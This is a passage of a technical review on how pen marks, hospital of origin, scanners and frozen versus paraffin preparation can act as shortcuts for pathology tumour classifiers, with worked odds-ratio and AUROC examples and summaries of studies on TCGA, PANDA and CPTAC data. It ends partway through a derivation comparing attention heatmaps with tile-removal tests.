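In an invented example, Hospital A supplies mostly tumour slides, and its pathologists mark many of them with a pen. Hospital B supplies mostly normal slides, and its pathologists rarely mark them.

| | Tumour slides | Tumour slides with ink | Normal slides | Normal slides with ink | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 140 | 100 | 5 | 10.2 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 10 | 400 | 5 | 8.8 |
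| Both | 500 | 150 | 500 | 10 | 21 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly ink and tumour go together. It is

OR = (a × d) / (b × c)

where a and b are the numbers of tumour slides with and without ink, and c and d are the same for normal slides. A value of 1 means no association. For both hospitals together it is (150 × 490) / (350 × 10) = 21.

The rule "ink means tumour" classifies 640 of the 1,000 slides correctly (the 150 inked tumour slides and the 490 normal slides without ink). Even though its overall accuracy is only 64%, ink is a very dependable cue where it appears, because 150 of the 160 inked slides, or 94%, show tumour. A network can use the ink on those slides and read the tissue on the rest.

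The pooled odds ratio is about twice that of either hospital. Hospital A supplies most of the tumours and also inks more slides, both with and without tumour, so some of the pooled association comes from the hospital. The association remains within each hospital, with an odds ratio of about 10 in A and 9 in B. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the two by dividing the sum of a × d / n over the hospitals by the sum of b × c / n, where n is the number of slides in each hospital. The result is 34.5 / 3.5, or 9.9.

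Each hospital's odds ratio rests on only five inked normal slides. The usual 95% interval is about 4 to 26 for A and 3 to 26 for B, so the data give no reason to think the hospitals differ. The odds ratios are also sensitive to detector errors, since five false pen detections on A's normal slides would cut its odds ratio from 10 to 5.

Folds could show a different pattern in the same two hospitals. Suppose they occur on 30% of all slides from A and 3% of all slides from B, regardless of diagnosis. Pooling the two hospitals then gives folds on 123 of 500 tumour slides and 42 of 500 normal slides, an odds ratio of 3.6, although the odds ratio within each hospital is exactly 1. Choosing equal numbers of tumour and normal slides from each hospital would remove this association, but not the one between ink and diagnosis, which exists within both hospitals.

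In this example, the hospital is a stronger cue than the ink. The rule "slides from A are tumours" is right 80% of the time, and adding ink to the rule raises its accuracy only to 80.5%. Whether a network can tell which hospital a slide came from therefore matters at least as much as the ink.

### Biopsies marked where the cancer is

Ink and diagnosis are more closely linked in a real collection of prostate biopsies from Stockholm than in the invented one. Ström, Kartasalo and colleagues (2019), in *Pathologist-Level Grading of Prostate Biopsies with Artificial Intelligence*, trained a system on 6,682 needle biopsies from a study of men aged 50 to 69. One pathologist graded them all and marked the cancerous parts with a pen. To make the training labels, software located each mark, looked for the nearest tissue within 2 millimetres, and labelled the stretch beside the mark as cancer.

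Any ink left visible in a tile would have revealed its label. Ström and colleagues separated ink from tissue by texture and colour and dropped any pixels that fell into both categories. But their tiles were about half a millimetre wide, and a tile at the edge of a thin biopsy can include some of the glass beside it, where the ink is. The system reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 1,631 biopsies from other men in the same study. The same pathologist had marked those biopsies too, so the score doesn't show whether ink contributed.

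A later project on prostate biopsies further strengthened the association between pen marks and diagnosis. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, exclude Stockholm slides whose pen marks conflict with the diagnosis, such as a marked slide with a benign report. This is a sensible check on the labels, since a conflict probably means a clerical error. But it also removes every inked benign slide and every unmarked cancer slide, the examples that could teach a model not to rely on ink. Anyone who filters a dataset this way should repeat the artifact counts afterwards.

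The same Stockholm study supplied about half the training data for PANDA, a 2020 competition in grading prostate cancer. *The PANDA challenge* (Bulten, Litjens and colleagues, 2020), the organisers' design document, explains that a Stockholm slide usually holds two sections of one biopsy, and that if there is cancer, one section has a pen mark beside it. The rest of the training data came from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, which took its labels from pathology reports.

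Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) report in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* that the training data consisted of 3,531 biopsies with tumour and 1,925 without from Stockholm, and 4,193 with and 967 without from Radboud. If all the Stockholm images followed the marking protocol and the Radboud slides had no ink, the rule "ink means tumour" would be right for every Stockholm biopsy but for only 61% of the whole collection. Pooling the two hospitals would then hide a perfect shortcut, whereas in the invented example it exaggerated the association.

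A model that depended on ink would miss cancers on unmarked slides. Bulten and colleagues examined 15 algorithms after the competition, and the representative one found 98.6% of the cancers in 741 biopsies from the United States. If those slides had no marks beside the cancer, it cannot have needed ink to find them. Its errors were mainly false positives. It correctly identified 92.9% of benign biopsies from the original two centres but only 75.2% of the American ones. Bulten and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the datasets and to decision thresholds set on European slides. They also noticed cutting artifacts among the biopsies that the algorithms often got wrong, but did not count them, so it is unclear whether these artifacts were more common in those biopsies than in others.

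Ink can also make blur follow the diagnosis. A scanner sets its focus at selected points on the slide, and according to Maleki and colleagues, a focus point that lands on ink considerably affects the quality of the scan. Mulliqi and colleagues exclude slides on which pen marks put most of the tissue out of focus. Slides with milder blur from the same cause pass this filter, and in a collection where ink marks cancer, they will mostly be cancer slides. Removing the ink from these images would leave the blur. Nobody has a reason to put folds or bubbles next to a tumour, so a project will usually have to count them itself to see whether they follow the diagnosis or the hospital.

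### Scanner, source and year

The scanner used can correlate with the diagnosis because of the order in which a project collects its slides. Ström and colleagues first scanned all 10 to 12 biopsies from each of 500 men with prostate cancer (5,662 slides) on a Hamamatsu scanner. Later they added men with high-grade cancer, 497 men with low-grade cancer and 139 without cancer, and scanned their slides on an Aperio scanner. They included every cancerous biopsy but only one randomly chosen benign biopsy from each added man with cancer, and a single biopsy from each man without cancer.

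The published counts imply that at least 69% of the Hamamatsu slides were benign, compared with at most 27% of the Aperio slides. The rule "Aperio means cancer" would be right about 70% of the time. It could not explain an AUROC of 0.997, but it would help a network separate benign slides from cancerous ones. Mulliqi and colleagues also give different dates for the Stockholm scans on these two types of machine, 2014 and 2017–2019.

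High-grade cancer was rare in the study, so Ström and colleagues also added 271 training slides, 248 of them from another Stockholm hospital. Only one of the 271 was benign, and the set supplied more than half (221 of 426) of the training slides with the highest cancer grade. None of the added slides were in the test set, so a network that learned to associate their source with high grade would have gained nothing from it in testing.

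In PANDA, all the Radboud slides were scanned on a 3DHISTECH scanner, and all the Stockholm slides on a Hamamatsu or an Aperio. Counting alone therefore can't separate the effect of the scanner from that of the hospital without rescanning some of the glass slides.

### Can a network recognise where a slide came from?

These associations matter only if networks can detect the scanner, hospital or year from the image. In *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021) tested this on 427 melanoma slides, each from a different patient, from five German institutes. They trained a standard image network, ResNet50, to predict four properties unrelated to the diagnosis, and kept the training short so that it would pick up only conspicuous differences. They measured performance by balanced accuracy.

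| Property | What the network had to tell apart | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | The same 54 slides, scanned on a Zeiss and on a Hamamatsu machine | 100% |
| Origin | Four institutes, all scanned on the same type of Zeiss machine | 97.9% |
| Patient age | Up to 48 years or over 78 | 87.5% |
| Preparation date | Slides made two years apart, in five comparisons | 56.1% to 83.5% |

The scanner result is the least confounded of the four, because both groups contain the same pieces of tissue on the same glass slides. Guessing would score 25% on origin. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the origin signal most likely comes from slide preparation, since the scanner type and image processing were the same throughout. The 95% interval for origin, 97.3% to 98.5%, is too narrow, because it reflects only the variation between five training runs and one of the four institutes contributed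 just 23 slides.

The tables include the year because slides from the same hospital can differ between years. At the Kiel institute, the network separated 2014 from 2016 with 82.0% balanced accuracy and 2015 from 2017 with 83.5%, but 2016 from 2018 with only 56.7%. A change in the laboratory's methods between 2015 and 2016 would produce this pattern, whereas gradual ageing of the slides alone should have made all three comparisons about equally easy. If a hospital collected its tumour slides before such a change and its normal slides after it, the problem would appear in a table by hospital and year but not in one by hospital alone.

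In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify the institution that had submitted each TCGA slide, using slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer.

Labels in TCGA vary by hospital too. For breast cancer, hormone receptor status, tumour subtype, mutations in the gene TP53 and three-year survival without progression all differed significantly between sites. The University of Chicago was the only site where most patients had African ancestry. When Howard and colleagues used slides from the same site for both training and testing, a network predicted the ancestry of breast cancer patients with an AUROC of 0.798. When they used each site for only one of the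 two, the AUROC fell to 0.507, about chance.

They repeated this comparison for 58 features across the six cancers, and the AUROC dropped by 0.069 on average. Of 56 features that had seemed predictable, 20 no longer were. The AUROC hardly dropped for features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as lobular versus ductal breast cancer. Hospital recognition may not have caused every failure, since some of the mutations are rare and their scores vary by chance. But the drops are largest where the label has little visible basis in the tissue and differs a lot between sites, as one would expect if the networks were recognising the hospital.

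### How much of the hospital signal is not colour

Stain colour differs between laboratories, so one way to look for other clues is to standardise the colour and test whether a network can still identify the hospital. Howard and colleagues tried several methods, including conversion to greyscale, and the average AUROC for identifying the site stayed above 0.85 for every cancer type. The remaining signal may come from tissue thickness, folds, focus and similar features, but this result doesn't show that.

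In one experiment from the same paper, researchers took 69 breast cancer patients from a single hospital, which should keep differences in preparation small, and added an artificial staining artifact to the slides of 23 of them. A network picked out these slides with an AUROC of 1.00. With the colour standardisation methods, the AUROC was still at least 0.934, so leftover colour differences could also explain the 0.85 in the real data.

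A network given only clinical information about the patients, such as age and tumour stage, predicted the site with an average AUROC of 0.623, so differences in the recorded patient data explain little of the signal. After the colours were standardised, texture measurements varied more between sites than average colour did. Section thickness, focus, image compression and the tissue itself all affect texture, and Howard and colleagues did not separate their effects. They consider staining the main cause because the image network's internal representation of the breast cancer slides ran from bluish to pinkish tiles, but they allow that processing, scanning and patient differences contribute.

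Schmitt and colleagues rule out scanner type as an explanation but report a single figure, 97.9%, for cutting, fixation, staining and mounting combined. Neither study therefore separately measures the effect of preparation differences other than colour. At most, they support the view that such differences probably add to a signal in which colour plays a large part.

A project can test whether artifacts follow the hospital by training a simple classifier on its own slides to predict the hospital from only the share of each slide affected by folds, bubbles, blur and pen. Any accuracy above chance on new patients shows that these artifacts differ between hospitals, provided the artifact detector works equally well on every hospital's colours. The result would be a minimum, because the detector would miss uneven thickness and other differences it has no class for. TCGA contains both frozen and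 paraffin slides, which should be counted separately.

### How strong an association has to be

Pathology foundation models can encode which hospital a slide came from, even though they are trained on slides from many hospitals. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested nine of these models, including UNI, without fine-tuning them. They used slides of squamous cell lung cancer from five TCGA sites and lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals. A linear classifier on the embeddings of single tiles predicted the site with over 90% accuracy for most models on the lung slides and almost perfectly on the lymph-node slides. After colour standardisation, accuracy for most models was still over 80% on the lung slides and over 97% on the lymph-node slides.

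They then deliberately linked the hospital to the diagnosis. From the lymph-node slides they built four training sets of 30,000 tiles, half tumour and half normal, and varied the share of tumour tiles from each hospital. In the most extreme training set, one hospital supplied all the tumour tiles and the other all the normal ones. The test tiles always had the reverse arrangement. Accuracy was above 90% when each hospital supplied half of the tumour tiles in training, but below 50% with the most extreme training set. That is worse than guessing, because the classifier was in effect sorting tiles by hospital. Standardising the colours improved accuracy but did not raise it to chance.

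The two mixtures in between are the most useful for interpreting a table of diagnoses by hospital. One hospital supplied two thirds of the tumour tiles in the first and five sixths in the second, which correspond to odds ratios of 4 and 25 between hospital and tumour. Accuracy had already dropped significantly at 25. Newer models, such as UNI and Virchow, held up somewhat better than older ones in both mixtures, even though the hospital was generally easier to identify from their embeddings. The invented hospitals A (400 tumour and 100 normal slides) and B (100 tumour and 400 normal) have an odds ratio of 16, between the two mixtures. These tests used only 14 slides per hospital and a complete reversal at test time, so the drop would usually be smaller in practice.

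Kömen and colleagues suggest that the classifiers rely on conspicuous differences such as staining or section thickness rather than on changes in the cells, but they did not test thickness by itself.

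## Frozen and paraffin sections in public archives

Pen marks and folds appear on only some slides in a collection, but every slide is either a frozen or a paraffin section. In TCGA, paraffin slides show tumours and almost all the normal tissue is on frozen slides, so a classifier that only distinguishes the two preparations can appear to detect cancer.

### What a TCGA slide name contains

TCGA gave every specimen a barcode, which also appears in the slide's file name. The Genomic Data Commons guide *TCGA Barcode* explains how to read one such as TCGA-02-0001-01C-01-TS1. The 02 identifies the institution that supplied the tissue, and 0001 identifies the patient. The next 01 is the sample type, with 01 to 09 for tumour and 10 to 19 for normal tissue. C is the third vial of that sample, and the following 01 is a portion of it weighing 100 to 120 milligrams. TS1 means the top slide of that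 portion, while BS and MS stand for bottom and middle slides.

DNA from the same portion has the barcode TCGA-02-0001-01C-01D, which is identical up to the portion number. The laboratory cut the slide beside the tissue it sent for sequencing, so the slide shows roughly which cells were sequenced. These TS, MS and BS slides are frozen sections. Slides with DX in that place are diagnostic slides, which are paraffin sections. An analyst can therefore tabulate hospital, tumour status and preparation from the file names.

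Frozen slides are the majority. In 2019, Kalra, Tizhoosh and colleagues (2019), in *Pan-Cancer Diagnostic Consensus Through Searching Archival Histopathology Images Using Artificial Intelligence*, counted 17,425 frozen and 11,579 paraffin slides among about 30,000, plus 116 with no stated preparation. For lung cancer, *Towards Computation- and Communication-efficient Computational Pathology* (2025) gives the counts by diagnosis as well:

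| TCGA lung slides | Adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma | Normal tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraffin | 541 | 512 | 0 |
| Frozen | 823 | 753 | 591 |

The normal tissue in TCGA is frozen because the project collected it for molecular assays. According to an archived TCGA page, the project needed normal material from the same patients to identify genetic changes found only in the tumour. For most patients this was blood, but some assays also included non-tumour tissue. Laboratories freeze tissue for such assays because freezing preserves DNA and RNA well, and the slides of normal tissue came from the frozen pieces. Paraffin slides of the tumours already existed because hospitals had needed them for diagnosis, but there was no such reason to make and submit paraffin slides of the normal controls.

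### An invented mixture

A developer who wants good images of tumours and also needs normal tissue may end up combining the two preparations. In this invented example, the collection has 1,100 slides:

| | Tumour | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Paraffin | 900 | 0 |
| Frozen | 100 | 100 |

The rule "paraffin means tumour, frozen means normal" correctly classifies the 900 paraffin tumours and the 100 frozen normals, so its accuracy is 1,000 / 1,100, or 91%. Calling every slide a tumour gives the same accuracy, which is why developers usually report balanced accuracy for uneven collections. Here, balanced accuracy makes the rule look even better, at 95%, because it classifies 90% of the tumours and 100% of the normal slides correctly. On the frozen slides alone, the rule misses every tumour and its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

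AUROC hides the problem too. Suppose a network scores every paraffin slide above every frozen one, and let a be its AUROC on the frozen slides alone. A randomly chosen tumour slide is a paraffin section with probability 0.9, in which case it outranks any normal slide. With probability 0.1 it is frozen, and then it outranks a random normal slide with probability a. The overall AUROC is therefore

0.9 + 0.1 × a

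A network that can't recognise tumour on frozen slides (a = 0.5) scores 0.95, and one that recognises it perfectly scores 1.00, so the ability to read frozen tissue changes the score by at most 0.05. Reporting the AUROC for frozen slides separately removes this effect.

Balancing the classes does not help. If the developer keeps a random 100 of the 1,000 tumour slides, about 90 will be paraffin, and the rule will be right on about 190 of the 200 remaining slides, or 95%. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which separated the effect of ink from that of the hospital in the earlier example, can't separate preparation from diagnosis here, because there are no normal paraffin slides to compare with the tumours. In a hospital whose routine slides are all paraffin sections, the rule would label every benign biopsy as cancer.

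Mixing frozen and paraffin sections also distorts the artifact counts. Any defect that is more common on frozen sections, such as holes from ice crystals, will appear to be associated with the normal label. Researchers can't check for this with the GrandQC masks released for TCGA, because the masks appear to leave out frozen slides.

The real lung slides could produce an even stronger shortcut. If a project combined the 1,053 paraffin tumours with the 591 frozen normals and left out the frozen tumours, a classifier could label every slide correctly by calling paraffin slides tumour and frozen slides normal. On all 3,220 slides, that rule would find only 40% of the tumours, for a balanced accuracy of 70%.

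The same archive is much safer for other questions. Among the lung tumours, 39.7% of the adenocarcinoma slides and 40.5% of the squamous carcinoma slides are paraffin sections, an odds ratio of 0.97. A network distinguishing these two cancers would therefore gain almost nothing from recognising whether a section is frozen or paraffin.

Studies of molecular markers need to check whether slide preparation is associated with each label. *Teacher-student collaborated multiple instance learning for pan-cancer PDL1 expression prediction* used 8,719 frozen and 2,966 paraffin slides from TCGA and a second archive to predict expression of PDL1, a gene that matters for immunotherapy. Its model could use preparation as a cue if the paraffin slides came mainly from cancers with high or low expression. In *Annotation-efficient deep learning for breast cancer whole-slide image classification*, the TCGA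 slides are frozen sections and those from the other three sources are paraffin sections, so preparation reveals whether a slide in the pooled set came from TCGA.

### Studies that kept to frozen slides

The most common way to avoid mixing frozen and paraffin slides is to use only frozen ones. *Deep learning-based cross-classifications reveal conserved spatial behaviors within tumor histological images* (Noorbakhsh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2020) did this for 19 cancer types, each with at least 25 normal samples, because TCGA had too few paraffin slides of normal tissue. Normal slides made up 24% of the frozen slides. The researchers cut the slides into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels at 20×, gave each tile its slide's label, and trained a separate network for each cancer type on 70% of the slides. They scored each slide by the share of its tiles that the network classified as tumour.

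The mean AUROC on the remaining slides was 0.995. Slide preparation can't explain this result, because every slide was a frozen section. Differences between hospitals could still have contributed, since Noorbakhsh and colleagues split the slides at random and the same institutions could appear in training and testing. Repeating the split by patient changed the result little.

Most of the errors were normal slides on which the network found too much tumour. Noorbakhsh and colleagues inspected these slides and often found poor quality, folds or heavy damage from freezing. The crowded nuclei in a fold could plausibly resemble a tumour, but the researchers did not test this. They also did not count folds on the tumour slides, so it is unclear whether the folds merely obscured normal tissue or the network had learned to associate them with tumour.

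*Aggregation of cohorts for histopathological diagnosis with deep morphological analysis* also used only frozen slides, for the same reason. It required at least 36 tumour and 36 normal slides per cancer, which left 12 cancer types. Each of its small training sets had 18 slides of each class, with at most one tumour and one normal slide from each patient. Using one preparation and balancing the classes left only a small part of the archive for each classifier.

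TCGA has normal paraffin tissue within its tumour slides. Jang, Song and Lee (2021), in *Generalizability of Deep Learning System for the Pathologic Diagnosis of Various Cancers*, outlined the normal and tumour regions on paraffin slides by hand and took tiles from both. Tumour and normal tiles could come from the same slide, so neither the preparation nor the hospital distinguished them. The drawback is the work of outlining the regions.

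### Training on one preparation and testing on the other

Jang, Song and Lee trained separate classifiers on the frozen and the paraffin slides of six cancers and tested each on both types of slide. No patient appeared in both training and test data. Another network first removed tiles with bubbles, blur, pen marks or folds, so obvious local artifacts should not explain much of the result.

When the training and test slides had the same preparation, the AUROC for single tiles was between 0.982 and 0.9995. When they did not, it fell for every cancer:

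| Cancer | Trained on paraffin, tested on frozen | Trained on frozen, tested on paraffin |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.915 | 0.933 |
| Stomach | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| Bladder | 0.955 | 0.812 |
| Colon and rectum | 0.941 | 0.781 |
| Liver | 0.613 | 0.622 |
| Bile duct | 0.896 | 0.477 |

The classifiers trained on paraffin slides average 0.87, and those trained on frozen slides average 0.75. The most extreme figure, 0.477 for bile duct cancer, is weak evidence by itself. Kalra and colleagues list only 51 TCGA patients with this cancer, and Jang, Song and Lee kept a tenth of the patients for testing, so the figure is based on about five people.

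The two sets of classifiers also learned from different kinds of labels. For frozen slides, each tile had the label of its whole slide, so any connective tissue on a tumour slide was labelled tumour. For paraffin slides, each tile had the label of the outlined region. Some of the loss may come from this difference rather than from freezing.

Changing the hospital and scanner together had a much smaller effect than changing the preparation, at least for colorectal and stomach cancer. The paraffin classifiers for these cancers scored 0.999 and 0.994, respectively, on paraffin slides from TCGA, and 0.993 and 0.991 on paraffin slides from Seoul St. Mary's Hospital, which used a Philips scanner.

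The drops show that freezing changes the features a tumour classifier relies on. They are not evidence of a shortcut, because each classifier was trained on only one preparation and could not have associated it with tumour. A network trained on both would easily detect the change, and the experiments by Kömen and colleagues, in which hospital was linked to diagnosis, suggest that it would use the change as a shortcut.

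In *Deep Learning-Driven Pathological Prediction of Lymph Node Metastasis*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 284 paraffin slides from TCGA to predict from the primary tumour whether a head and neck cancer had spread to the lymph nodes of the neck. The AUROC was 0.821 on 71 other TCGA paraffin slides, 0.730 on 329 paraffin slides from a Chinese hospital, and 0.485 on 282 frozen slides from TCGA. They had already excluded frozen slides with damaged tissue, ink or folds.

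Many of the frozen slides must have come from patients whose paraffin slides were also in the study, because TCGA has only about 500 patients with this cancer and the two sets total 637 slides, with one per patient in each set. The model therefore failed on another piece of tumour from some of the same patients. But the signal was already weak in paraffin, where single tiles reached an AUROC of only about 0.67 to 0.69, so a smaller change could destroy it than would be needed to hide a tumour.

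Measuring fairly how much freezing itself obscures requires frozen and paraffin sections from the same patients, with classifiers trained separately on each. In *Frozen-to-Paraffin*, Gadermayr, Tschuchnig and colleagues (2020) used such pairs from 40 patients with thyroid nodules. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish two types of thyroid tumour and repeated the random split into training and test slides 32 times. Paraffin sections gave the best accuracy in 32 of 36 configurations. In the other four, frozen sections that software had converted to look like paraffin sections did best. The frozen sections were 5 micrometres thick and the paraffin sections 2 micrometres, so thickness may explain part of the frozen sections' disadvantage.

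Kalra and colleagues found a similar disadvantage for frozen slides in an image search engine. The engine predicted each TCGA slide's tumour group by a vote among the ten most similar slides of the same preparation, drawn from all organs. Predictions were more accurate for paraffin slides in 12 of the 13 groups, and slightly more accurate for frozen slides in the remaining group, gynaecological tumours. For endocrine tumours, the prediction was correct for 77% of paraffin slides and 35% of frozen ones. For brain tumours, the figures were 92% and 84%.

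On other tasks, classifiers can perform almost equally well on frozen and paraffin slides. Noorbakhsh and colleagues used both preparations to distinguish subtypes within ten tissues for which TCGA has roughly equal numbers of frozen and paraffin tumour slides. Accuracy was comparable, though generally higher on paraffin, most clearly for brain tumours and sarcomas. *Joint Modelling Histology and Molecular Markers for Cancer Classification* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.881 on paraffin and 0.892 on frozen slides for classifying gliomas, a group of brain tumours, but slightly lower scores on frozen slides for the molecular markers. Developers therefore can't assume that performance drops by a fixed amount on frozen tissue and have to report results for each preparation.

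### Foundation models on frozen slides

Most pathology foundation models were trained mainly on paraffin slides. In *A clinical-grade universal foundation model for intraoperative pathology*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one called CRISP on 81,667 frozen slides from three medical centres and TCGA. They compared it with several existing models on frozen slides. For each model, a smaller network called the aggregator made the diagnosis from the foundation model's embeddings.

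CRISP had an average AUROC of 0.970 across 21 tasks distinguishing benign from malignant tissue. On five of the more difficult sets it averaged 0.957, 3.5% higher than the widely used model Virchow2, which implies that Virchow2 scored about 0.92. CRISP's advantage was larger when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. With the cutoff set to catch 95% of the breast cancers that had spread to the first lymph nodes, it correctly cleared 85.1% of the unaffected cases, 30.7% better than the second-best model.

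Features learned mainly from paraffin slides are therefore useful on frozen slides, but less so than features learned from frozen slides. The preparation may not explain the whole advantage in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. Seven of the 21 tasks used slides from institutions that were not new to CRISP, so it may also have benefited from earlier exposure to their staining and scanners. On the 14 tasks from new institutions, its average was still 0.967.

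The comparison is also less demanding than that of Jang, Song and Lee, because the aggregators were trained on frozen slides. Zhao and colleagues trained one of them on 1,573 frozen slides of six organs, then tested it on three outside collections that also included other organs. CRISP's AUROC was 0.953, 0.973 and 0.960, and it beat the next-best model by 7.7% and 6.0% on two of the collections. Applying an aggregator trained on paraffin slides directly to frozen ones would be a harder test, and closer to what happens when a hospital uses such a tool during surgery.

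Two single-organ foundation models from May 2026 were also tested on frozen slides. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.908 on four tasks at its own centre and 0.985 at outside centres. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the model only had to distinguish benign from malignant tissue on the outside slides, while the tasks at its own centre included predicting lymph node metastasis from the primary tumour.

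*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) covers 11 collections from five centres and uses the final paraffin diagnosis as the correct answer. It specifies that the images show the original frozen slides, not paraffin sections made later from the remaining frozen tissue. Pathology departments often make these paraffin sections to check the diagnosis, and an archive may hold both types of slide under the same case. If a label records only that a case had a frozen section during surgery, the scan could show either type.

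TCGA's frozen slides are not typical of those made during surgery. Laboratories cut them to document research material, with no surgical team waiting for an answer. Cao and colleagues nevertheless describe them as intraoperative specimens, and *Towards Computation- and Communication-efficient Computational Pathology* uses them to represent diagnosis during surgery. A classifier's good score on these slides is weaker evidence that it will work during surgery than a good score on slides from actual operations.

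### CPTAC as an outside test

Many projects that train a model on TCGA test it on slides from a different source, the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC), a US programme that studies tumour proteins. *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers* used 3,481 CPTAC slides from 1,329 patients. It describes the slides of lung adenocarcinoma, colon cancer and glioblastoma (an aggressive brain tumour) as frozen sections and those of the other four cancers as paraffin sections.

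*Deep learning integrates histopathology and proteogenomics at a pan-cancer level* describes all its CPTAC slides, from six cancers including lung adenocarcinoma, as paraffin sections that mirror the frozen samples used for molecular analysis. This agrees with the previous account for squamous lung cancer and cancers of the head and neck, pancreas and uterus, but contradicts it for lung adenocarcinoma, one of the most studied cancers.

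Whether slides are frozen or paraffin affects what an outside test measures. If a model trained on paraffin slides from TCGA does badly on frozen slides from CPTAC, the cause may be the preparation and not the new hospitals. If it was trained on frozen slides and CPTAC's are paraffin, a good result is more impressive because the preparation changed too. Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained classifiers only on frozen TCGA slides and tested them on 1,055 adenocarcinoma and 1,060 squamous carcinoma slides from CPTAC. The two lung classifiers scored between 0.95 and 0.98. If the squamous slides are paraffin sections, as both accounts state, the classifiers worked well despite the change of preparation. Averaging over the many tiles of a slide probably helped, since Jang, Song and Lee measured 0.933 on single tiles for a model trained on frozen slides and tested on paraffin ones.

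CPTAC is also better than TCGA for detecting this shortcut because it includes many normal slides. The squamous carcinoma set that Noorbakhsh and colleagues used had 372 normal and 688 tumour slides. If a cancer's tumour and normal slides were all prepared the same way, whether frozen or paraffin, a model that had learned "paraffin means tumour" would give both groups the same answer, and its AUROC would fall to about 0.5. This test requires checking that the two groups' preparation matches.

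### Recognising the preparation from the image

Where the records are missing or contradictory, software can predict whether a section is frozen or paraffin. Thaeter, Niedermair and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology*, cite an earlier network that took a majority vote over thousands of tiles at 40×. It was right for 98.9% of slides but needed at least 10 seconds per slide. Thaeter and colleagues wanted a check that could run before the full scan, so they used only the thumbnail, a small overview image that most scanners store with each slide.

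Their model cuts the thumbnail into 32 tiles, processes each with UNI and averages the 32 predictions, which takes 21 milliseconds. They trained it on 1,200 slides from the Technical University of Munich, half frozen and half paraffin, and tested it on four collections:

| Test slides | Number | Scanner | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 480 | Leica GT450 DX | 89% | 0.94 |
| TCGA | 8,800 | Leica AT2 | 81% | 0.88 |
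| Augsburg | 695 | Philips | 56% | 0.72 |
| Regensburg | 202 | 3DHISTECH | 50% | 0.72 |

The Regensburg slides were half frozen and half paraffin, so giving every slide the same label would also produce an accuracy of 50%. The F1 score of 0.66 is close to the 0.67 that would result from labelling every slide as the positive class. With an AUROC of 0.72, the model still ranked the slides better than chance, but its cutoff from Munich did not work in Regensburg. A few dozen local slides of known preparation would be enough to set a new cutoff but would not improve the ranking.

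Thaeter and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the scanners' colour, optics and method of making thumbnails. Augsburg and Regensburg each used a different scanner, so the comparison can't strictly separate the scanner's effect from the laboratory's. The TCGA result supports their explanation, though. The AUROC fell much less on the TCGA slides, which come from many laboratories but, like the training slides, from a Leica scanner.

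A tumour classifier could still detect the preparation easily, despite these weak results. Nuclei are not visible in a thumbnail, so the thumbnail model presumably relied on coarse features such as colour and tissue outline, which vary between scanners. A classifier working on tiles at 20× or 40× has the cell detail that made the earlier network almost perfect. For an archive such as CPTAC, a tile-based check or a pathologist's review of a sample from each cancer, with tumour and normal slides sampled separately, would be more dependable than a thumbnail model from another hospital.

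## Heatmaps and removal tests: does the model use the artifact?

Counting artifacts by diagnosis, hospital and preparation shows which shortcuts a model could learn from a collection, but not whether it learned them. Researchers usually check with a heatmap, which shows the parts of an image the model weighted or relied on. A removal test is more direct because it takes the suspected artifact out of the input and reruns the unchanged model. The two checks can disagree because of how a multiple-instance model combines tiles into a diagnosis.

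### Attention, contribution and the effect of removal

An attention heatmap colours each tile by its attention weight a_k, the tile's share of the pooled slide vector. Lu and colleagues present the heatmaps from their method, CLAM, as showing how much each tissue region contributes to the prediction. But Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* that attention-based explanations do not faithfully capture how the model decides.

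The arithmetic supports the objection. The simplest final classifier, a weighted sum of the pooled vector's entries, produces a margin, which is the model's score for tumour minus its score for normal tissue. With learned weights u and a constant b, the margin splits into one term per tile:

margin = b + Σ a_k g_k, where g_k = uᵀ h_k

The tile's own score g_k is positive if its content favours tumour and negative if it favours normal tissue. The tile's contribution is the product a_k g_k. The model learns the parameters behind a_k separately from those behind g_k, so a tile can have a large attention weight and a score near zero. An invented slide with b = 0 illustrates this:

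| Tiles | Share of attention | Average score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Tumour | 0.30 | 5 | 1.50 |
| Other tissue | 0.10 | −2 | −0.20 |

The margin is 1.36, which gives a tumour probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.36)) = 0.80. On a heatmap the ink would look like the basis of the diagnosis, although it contributes almost nothing.

Removing the ink tiles has yet another effect. The attention weights must still add up to 1, so those of the remaining tiles grow in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. The margin rises to 3.25 and the probability to 0.96. The ink had been diluting the evidence for tumour, even though its own contribution was slightly positive. In general, if the removed tiles hold a share A of the attention and have an attention-weighted average score g_R, and the remaining tiles have an average score g_0, removal lowers the margin by

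A × (g_R − g_0)

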